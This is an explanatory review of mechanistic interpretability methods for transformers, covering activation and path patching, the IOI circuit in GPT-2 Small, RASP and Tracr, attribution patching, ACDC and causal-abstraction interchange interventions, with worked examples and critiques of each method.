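Even a simple prompt makes a model do many things at once. To continue "The Colosseum is in", it has to handle English, a landmark and a question of location. Researchers separate these by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, usually by copying activations from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of pair determines what the comparison can find:

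| First prompt | Second prompt | What the comparison locates |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | handling of the landmark |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | handling of the language |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | choice of which fact to recall |

Comparing the two prompts cannot reveal how a model handles anything they share. For example, a pair that swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can reveal the parts of a model that track which leader the text is about, but not the parts that establish that the answer should be a country.

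When Wang and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with an average, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. Mueller and colleagues say that the contrasting input largely defines the task. For instance, if the contrasting input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different problem from choosing between Mary and John.

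### What narrow tasks cost

Researchers mostly study arithmetic, formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets) and templated sentences, for practical reasons. They know the right answer to every input, can generate as many inputs as they need, and can change one thing at a time. Textbook algorithms can often serve as hypotheses, and small models can learn the tasks.

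Choosing tasks for these advantages also biases the results. Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI partly because an interpretable algorithm solves it. Finding interpretable algorithms for tasks chosen this way is weak evidence that Transformers also use them to write a summary or judge an argument.

A circuit found on one template may not explain the same task when the prompt is worded differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues saw the same dependence on templates in IOI and a third task, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are unlimited ways to phrase the task.

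A model could run the same steps on different parts, so different connections do not necessarily mean a different algorithm. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, have better evidence that the steps differ. They traced the signals that attention heads receive and found that the heads identify the right name in IOI by different mechanisms depending on the prompt's format. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2, while the wording mattered most in the small model Pythia-160M. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a milder effect in larger models that rate text. When the researchers paraphrased the rating prompt, many connections changed, but the overlap in components stayed above 45%.

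Yao and colleagues found much better transfer. Using only sentences like "The key to the cabinet", they identified 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B. They then swapped the activations of these components between the singular and plural versions of a sentence, and measured the effect on the verb as a percentage of the effect of swapping the subject itself. The result was 83% on the original template, 78% to 89% on three other sentence structures, and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. The components failed on templates with an added adverb.

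Wu and colleagues counted shared connections, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether one fixed set of parts controls the output. A small shared core could pass Yao and colleagues' test even if most of the minor connections vary, but that hardly explains an overlap near zero. The models probably differ too, since Pythia-1B is several times larger than the two that Wu and colleagues tested this way. For now, a claim about how a model performs a task needs testing on phrasings that were not used to find the circuit.

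### Making rival algorithms disagree

Wang and colleagues proposed this algorithm for IOI:

1. Find all the names so far.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the remaining name.

A plausible alternative is to find the subject of the last clause and output the other name. Both algorithms output "Mary" in the original example, but they give different results on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary felt tired, so John gave a drink to". The alternative still outputs "Mary", while the first algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. Writing the first algorithm down this precisely makes it clear that it is incomplete for sentences outside the templates.

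Other rivals agree on every possible input and differ only in their intermediate variables. Step 2 could pass on the identity of the repeated name ("John") or its position ("the second name"). To separate these versions, take two prompts:

- "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to"
- "John and Mary went to the store. John gave milk to"

The answer to both prompts is "Mary". Suppose a researcher runs the first prompt but gives the variable from step 2 the value it has in the second prompt. If the variable stores the identity of the repeated name, its value is "John" in both runs and the output stays "Mary". If it stores the position of that name, it now points to the first name, so the model rules out Mary and answers "John". Wang and colleagues' account includes heads that write the position of the repeated name, so it makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

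### RASP

English descriptions of algorithms easily hide steps that a Transformer can't perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of the architecture. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each token position, and there are three basic operations:

- **Elementwise** operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
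- **Select** compares every pair of positions and marks which ones each position should read from, like an attention pattern.
- **Aggregate** averages a variable over the selected positions, like the part of an attention head that copies information.

The following program decides whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's:

```
is_a   = 1 if tokens == "a" else 0
sofar  = select(indices, indices, <=)
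frac_a = aggregate(sofar, is_a)
answer = "a" if frac_a > 0.5 else "b"
```

On the input "a b b a a", the variables take these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a | b | b | a | a |
| `is_a` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| positions selected by `sofar` | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| `frac_a` | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| `answer` | a | b | b | b | a |

The first line is elementwise and marks each "a" with a 1. The second lets every position read from itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks, so the last position gets (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. The fourth compares 0.6 with one half, and the final answer is "a". The program also specifies what happens in a tie, which the word "majority" does not.

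The original RASP lets each position read from the whole input, but a position in a language model can read only from itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a version of RASP with that restriction. The program above obeys it because its second line uses `<=`.

For strings of odd length, a very different solution is to sort the tokens and output the middle one. Sorting "a b b a a" gives "a a a b b", whose middle token is again "a". This takes more layers as a RASP program, because each aggregate becomes an attention head, which must come after everything it depends on. The counting program has only one aggregate, whereas Weiss and colleagues' sorting program already needs two layers, and fetching the middle token adds a third.

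A model with too few layers for one program can still do the task with another algorithm. Weiss and colleagues trained Transformers of the sizes their programs required, and then smaller ones. With one layer fewer, accuracy at reversing a string fell from 99.9% to 23.1%, but accuracy at sorting hardly changed, at 99.0%. The one-layer sorting model had apparently learned to count how often each token occurred and work out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible when there are few different tokens.

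Even a model of the right size may not follow the program. The program for reversal first finds the length of the input by averaging a marker for the first position over all positions, then taking the reciprocal. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) works through an example with five tokens, where the average is 0.2. The trained model's second layer fetched tokens as the program does, but its first layer attended mostly to the last position instead of evenly to all positions.

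RASP programs have an advantage over circuits as a way to state hypotheses. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a circuit usually applies to one template and one input length, while a program covers all lengths. For example, a circuit for majority on five tokens would list five connections into the last position, while a program would use one aggregate for any number of tokens. Huang and colleagues extract programs from trained models using their own dialect of RASP, which also allows unevenly weighted averages, as real attention does.

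### Tracr

Researchers who propose an algorithm for a trained model have no known correct algorithm to compare it with. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) addresses this with a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working Transformer. Researchers can then test a method for finding algorithms by checking whether it recovers the program from the compiled model.

Tracr first builds a graph of which variables depend on which and computes the values each variable can take. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, then assigns these to layers in an order that respects the dependencies. Finally, it gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable, and assembles the weight matrices.

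Lindner and colleagues' main example is nearly the same as the first three lines of the majority program, with "x" in place of "a". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marker for "x", and one holds the fraction. The first MLP computes the marker and the second attention layer averages it. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are present only because the Transformer architecture requires them. In the full majority program, the last MLP would compare the fraction with one half.

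Unlike most trained models, compiled models have no layer normalisation (a rescaling step), and no two of their variables share a direction, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model. To make the test more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unneeded variables and stored less important ones in superposition. Mueller and colleagues instead trained a model to implement a known circuit for IOI, so that they could check which connections each method got right.

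### What one forward pass can compute

The architecture rules out some algorithms before any experiment. A forward pass through GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers, so information can move between positions at most 12 times in succession. RASP reflects this limit by having no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input.

Twelve layers can still compute what would take a serial algorithm more than 12 steps. Suppose a prompt lists links between rooms and the model must follow eight of them in a row. It could first combine the links in pairs, at all positions at once, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. That takes three rounds instead of eight. An algorithm that takes one step per layer is therefore only one candidate.

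Theorists study what Transformers can compute as the input grows while the number of layers stays fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers find. The most important class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length and the gates may take a majority vote. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates.

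The results depend on how precisely the model stores numbers and on how many intermediate tokens it may write before it answers. For an input of $n$ tokens and a fixed number of layers:

| Precision | Written steps | What the Transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| constant | none | at most AC⁰ |
| about log *n* bits | none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log *n* bits | about log *n* | at most L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
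| about log *n* bits | proportional to *n* | all regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive ones |
| about log *n* bits | polynomial in *n* | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The first row comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) and applies directly to the majority program. To distinguish 50 a's from 49 in a 99-token input, a model has to store fractions that differ by about 0.01, and the difference shrinks as the input grows. A model with constant precision therefore can't count once the input is long enough. The same paper confirms the second row for fixed-point numbers but leaves open whether it holds for floating-point, which real models use. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a related result that TC⁰ functions can approximate any fixed-depth Transformer with softmax attention extremely closely. Under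 standard assumptions in complexity theory, such a Transformer cannot decide in one pass whether two points in an arbitrarily large graph are connected.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) covers the effect of writing out intermediate steps, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for the complexity class P. Writing out steps helps because each new token re-enters at the first layer, so the model can continue from an intermediate result. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

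None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's models refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Other theorems about Transformers assumed the hypothesis or its stronger form, including theorems that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time. Their proofs no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions could still be true.

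The limits on what a fixed-depth model can compute are most useful when a proposed algorithm is meant to work on inputs of any length. Real prompts are finite, and the model may be able to do something on a short prompt that it could not do in general.

### AlgEval

Researchers usually invent new candidate algorithms for each task. *Position* (Eberle, McGee et al., 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability too often explores circuits without a hypothesis, and proposes a research programme called AlgEval to make the process more systematic. AlgEval would include a shared catalogue of "primitives", such as copying a token, detecting a duplicate or suppressing attention to a word, with each primitive linked to simple tasks that require it and known mechanisms that implement it. Researchers would then study how models combine primitives, and use ablations to check that each one matters.

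Eberle and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1 navigates a small tree of connected rooms. The prompt described the rooms and a path, and the model answered yes or no. The candidate algorithms were breadth-first search, which checks all nearby rooms before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end. For each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers treated the two rooms with the most similar representations as the step the model was carrying out. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched depth-first search. Attention from the final token was significantly stronger to the correct path than to the wrong one in 14 of the 32 layers, and the reverse was true in three. The researchers suggest that the model gradually shifts attention towards the goal instead of searching exhaustively.

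The candidate algorithms were specific enough to be falsified, which is a strength. But the test also assumed that each layer performs one step and that the similarity between two rooms reveals which step it is. If either assumption is wrong, a model that does search could get the same low scores. The evidence is correlational and includes none of the ablations that AlgEval itself calls for. The prompt also comes from earlier work showing that language models struggle with this kind of navigation, so it is a poor choice for studying how a model succeeds.

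A catalogue would still save work if the same primitives recur across tasks, and some evidence suggests they do. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the IOI circuit, where they help detect that a name has occurred before. Induction heads are better known for continuing repeated sequences, so an entry based on one task can mislead a researcher who finds the same head in another. Franco and colleagues found that models reuse components for IOI in several languages but often pass language-specific signals between them. The catalogue would therefore need to record each component's name and what it receives and sends in each setting.

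## Locating the parts of the model that do the work

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and the three-step algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) does not specify which of them find the repeated name. To locate those heads, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. These methods differ in how precise the change is and how many runs they need.

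### Ablation

The simplest change is to remove a component. A researcher replaces an attention head's output with an uninformative value and measures how much worse the model does the task. Testing every head in GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs per prompt, plus one run of the intact model.

Something has to take the place of the missing output:

- **Zero ablation** uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.
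- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. It removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share.
- **Resample ablation** uses the head's output on a different prompt, so that later layers receive a value the head really produces.

The choice of ablation method can determine which parts appear to matter. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from the Tracr model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its attention head needs each token's position, which it gets from the input. Positions don't change from one prompt to another, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the connection that supplies it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection turns out to be essential. Both results are correct,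 because working out the positions counts as part of the task under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Redundancy also makes ablation misleading. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

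### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. For indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

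1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

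Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, and a negative value means it pushed the model further towards "John".

A recovery of 0.8 does not mean that the component performs 80% of the computation. If either of two heads can perform the task alone, each scores 1. A component near the output can also score highly just because it passes along what earlier components computed.

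The direction of copying also matters, because researchers who patch in only one direction can miss much of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Copying in this direction therefore identifies only the neuron. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run breaks the behaviour at the head, the neuron and both words, and so identifies them all. When either of two components is enough on its own, copying clean activations into the corrupted run reveals both, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour.

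Some early studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words instead of swapping the words. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as swapping did. They recommend swapping, because noise can push the model into states it never normally enters. They also prefer to measure effects by the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. If corruption has already driven that probability close to zero, it can't fall much further, so a component that works against the right answer may go unnoticed.

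Patching one component at a time takes about as many runs as ablation, and it can miss known parts of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the IOI task, they detected only one of the three heads mainly responsible for writing the answer.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching sends the altered activation to only one of those components. It can show, for example, whether a head affects the output directly or only through another head.

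Wang and colleagues introduced path patching and used it to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. They took each head's activation on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, passed it only to the chosen target, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the target. Patching the paths from three heads in the last layers caused large drops in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". These heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and when the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the heads' top five outputs more than 95% of the time. They called these heads name movers. To find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", they patched the paths into the heads' queries and identified four "S-inhibition" heads, where S stands for the subject of the last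 clause, "John". Two more rounds of patching traced the information back to heads that detect the repetition of "John".

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Reads at | Attends mostly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | copies "John" forward by one position |
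| Induction | second "John" | "went" | sends the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | last token | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | last token | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last token | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last token | varies | replaces the name movers if they are missing |

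The duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads correspond to the algorithm's three steps: find the names, remove the repeated one, and output the one that remains. The negative name movers do not correspond to any of these steps. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the heads that detect the repetition pass on the name "John" or its position. They replaced the output of these heads with their output on other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the name differed but its position didn't, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore mostly pass on the position. The S-inhibition heads send both the name and its position to the name movers,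 but the position has the larger effect.

Path patching takes a lot of compute because each new target requires its own sweep over the earlier heads. The "direct" paths that Wang and colleagues used also run through MLP layers, so part of an effect attributed to a head may come from an MLP. The model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer, but they otherwise left the MLPs intact and did not explain them.

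### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit alone to perform like the whole model. With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the average logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of the whole model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. This tests for redundancy: if the model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy breaks the circuit but not the model. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. These produced gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out parts of the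 model that can perform much of the task.

**Minimality** requires every head to affect the output, at least when certain other heads are missing. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test of a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete than the full one. Both circuits failed about equally badly when the most damaging sets were removed.

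If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, as this account claims, repeating both names should confuse it. The researchers tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The three-step algorithm gives no answer on such prompts, yet the model still chose correctly 77% of the time, so it must also use something besides that algorithm.

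### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to write the answer. The researchers classed the eight most influential of these as backup name movers, though only four had closely resembled name movers before the removal.

Other models also compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later attention layer appears to take over after an earlier one is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensates for the loss of many heads in its later layers.

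Backup makes important heads look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that later components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. The effect would usually still be visible, but a ranking based on ablation could put the head far too low.

It is also unclear whether backup heads belong in an account of the algorithm. They do little of this work in the intact model, so an ablation experiment partly measures how the model responds to damage. Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this.

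### How much the 87% depends on the test

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with different forms of ablation. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the circuit scored much higher. With mean ablation at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Switching to resample ablation lowered the scores, and so did ignoring token positions.

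The percentage also depends on how it is averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Although the circuit matches the model on average, it doesn't on many individual prompts. A few scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

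Some of the variation is systematic, as the circuit was more faithful on prompts that mention the repeated name first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced sparse autoencoder features through GPT-2 Small and found subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders. The study also largely confirmed the earlier head-level account, so the problem is more that the IOI circuit's 87% score is not fixed than that the circuit is wrong.

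### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately becomes impractical in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to the connections between components. If $L$ is the measure of performance and $a$ the activation that a connection carries, the estimated effect of corrupting that connection is

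$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The derivative is the slope of $L$ at the clean activation. Multiplying it by the change in the activation gives the exact effect on $L$ if $L$ changes in a straight line. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation changes by 4, the estimate is 2. But if $L$ levels off after the first unit of change, the true effect is only 0.5. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the slopes), however many connections there are.

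Real models often depart from the linear approximation that attribution patching uses. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the method misses important components. An attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position has a slope close to zero, even if a large change would redirect its attention. Positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, which leaves a small and unreliable estimate. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

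Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of this error came from the nonlinear response of later layers rather than from the component itself. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Adding a term for the curvature of $L$, which takes one more backward pass, moved it up to 12th. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases but more than doubled it in Pythia-410M on IOI, where the researchers had to split the change into smaller steps.

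Another remedy is to patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors found there to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates. The correction works because, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction.

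### Automated edge pruning

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. The researcher supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold. ACDC then works from the output back to the input:

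1. Replace what one edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model.
3. If the increase is below the threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

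ACDC tests edges one at a time, so it needs a very large number of runs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The result also depends on the settings, and in their experiments, moving to the next threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. ACDC can also miss components that work against the right answer, since deleting them improves performance. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers only when they compared full output probabilities and set a very small threshold.

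Syed and colleagues replaced the edge-by-edge search with attribution patching, which scores every edge at once, and kept the highest-scoring edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on average across three tasks, even though its scores were inaccurate. They suggest using it first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. But human-found circuits are an imperfect standard, and matching one does not guarantee that a circuit works. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that did well on the MIB benchmark. In models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by ACDC recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG recovered only 2–15%. Scoring each edge separately can select edges that don't form a working path.

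Other methods use gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, balancing performance against the size of the circuit. One of these is Edge Pruning, which recovers circuits more faithfully but needs extra memory and changes to the model's architecture, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes nodes instead, on the grounds that edge-by-edge search is intractable in large models.

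Lenient testing can make any of these circuits look better than it is. If a researcher keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, parts of the model that the search discarded still contribute to the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Why a circuit is not yet an algorithm

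ACDC outputs a list of connections. For IOI, that list could be identical whether the early heads pass on the name "John" or its position. Wang and colleagues could tell these algorithms apart only by running further experiments on what the heads write. Conmy and colleagues also treat explaining the components as a separate step after the search.

Knowing what a head does on other tasks is not enough to establish its role in a circuit. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend to "went", which is not the answer, and the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer.

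Different circuits don't necessarily implement different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues had models copy a token from an earlier random sequence, and extracted separate circuits for common and rare words. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on new samples from the same group also produced different circuits, so much of the variation seems to come from the search selecting among interchangeable connections.

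Two circuits can look similar or different depending on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from models trained to predict steps in simple proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their top attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. The overlap in connections was low throughout.

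A circuit is also specific to the prompts used to find it. Wang and colleagues defined theirs by heads at particular token positions, such as the second mention of the subject, so it does not specify what should happen in a sentence with three names, two of them repeated. Under the three-step algorithm, the model should output the one name that isn't repeated, but the circuit doesn't establish whether GPT-2 Small follows that rule.

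## Testing whether the model runs the proposed algorithm

A proposed algorithm specifies what each part of a circuit holds, so it predicts what the model will output if a researcher replaces one of those values with another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-stage procedure for testing such predictions. The researcher writes down an algorithm, looks for parts of the network that could hold its variables, and checks by experiment whether those parts play the same causal role as the variables.

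### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this procedure is called causal abstraction. It starts from two descriptions of one computation, the network with all its activations and the algorithm with its few variables. An alignment connects them by assigning each variable its own part of the network and translating that part's activations into values of the variable. It ignores any remaining activations.

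An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if a researcher gets the same result by intervening on the network and then translating, or by translating first and then intervening on the algorithm:

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ is the state of the network on input $x$ after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's inputs and activations into the algorithm's terms, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that the alignment can translate. With no intervention, it requires only that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. If the network is accurate, any correct algorithm for the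 task meets this requirement.

Most conceivable activations never occur on any input, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines the translation only for those that do. Such an activation translates to the value that the variable takes when the algorithm runs on the same input. This definition leads to an experiment called an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a predicted output for each patch. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input, but replaces one part's activation with the one from a run on a "source" input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

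An older approach is to train a classifier, called a probe, to read a variable's value from the activations. But a probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. If an interchange intervention changes the output as predicted, that shows the network uses it.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network correctly computes $a+b+c$, and a researcher thinks it adds $a$ and $b$ first and stores the result at some internal location. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). The researcher then copies the activation at that location from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish.

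If the location holds $a+b$, the network now adds the source's 4 + 5 to the base's 3 and outputs 12. If the location holds $b+c$, it adds the base's 1 to the source's 5 + 7 and outputs 13. An output of 16 means the location already holds the finished answer, and 6 means the swap had no effect.

These inputs are not ideal, since a location that holds $a+c$ would also give 13. The original example from 2021 is less informative still. It uses the source (4, 5, 6), and all three ways of adding two numbers first then predict 12. The source (2, 4, 7) works much better:

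| What the location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| *b* | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| *c* | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The numbers in (2, 4, 7) differ from those in the base by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these differences adds up to a different total.

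A single swap could produce the right number by luck, so researchers repeat the experiment with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps where network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps do nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Almost any location in an accurate network will therefore score high on a test set in which most swaps leave the right answer unchanged.

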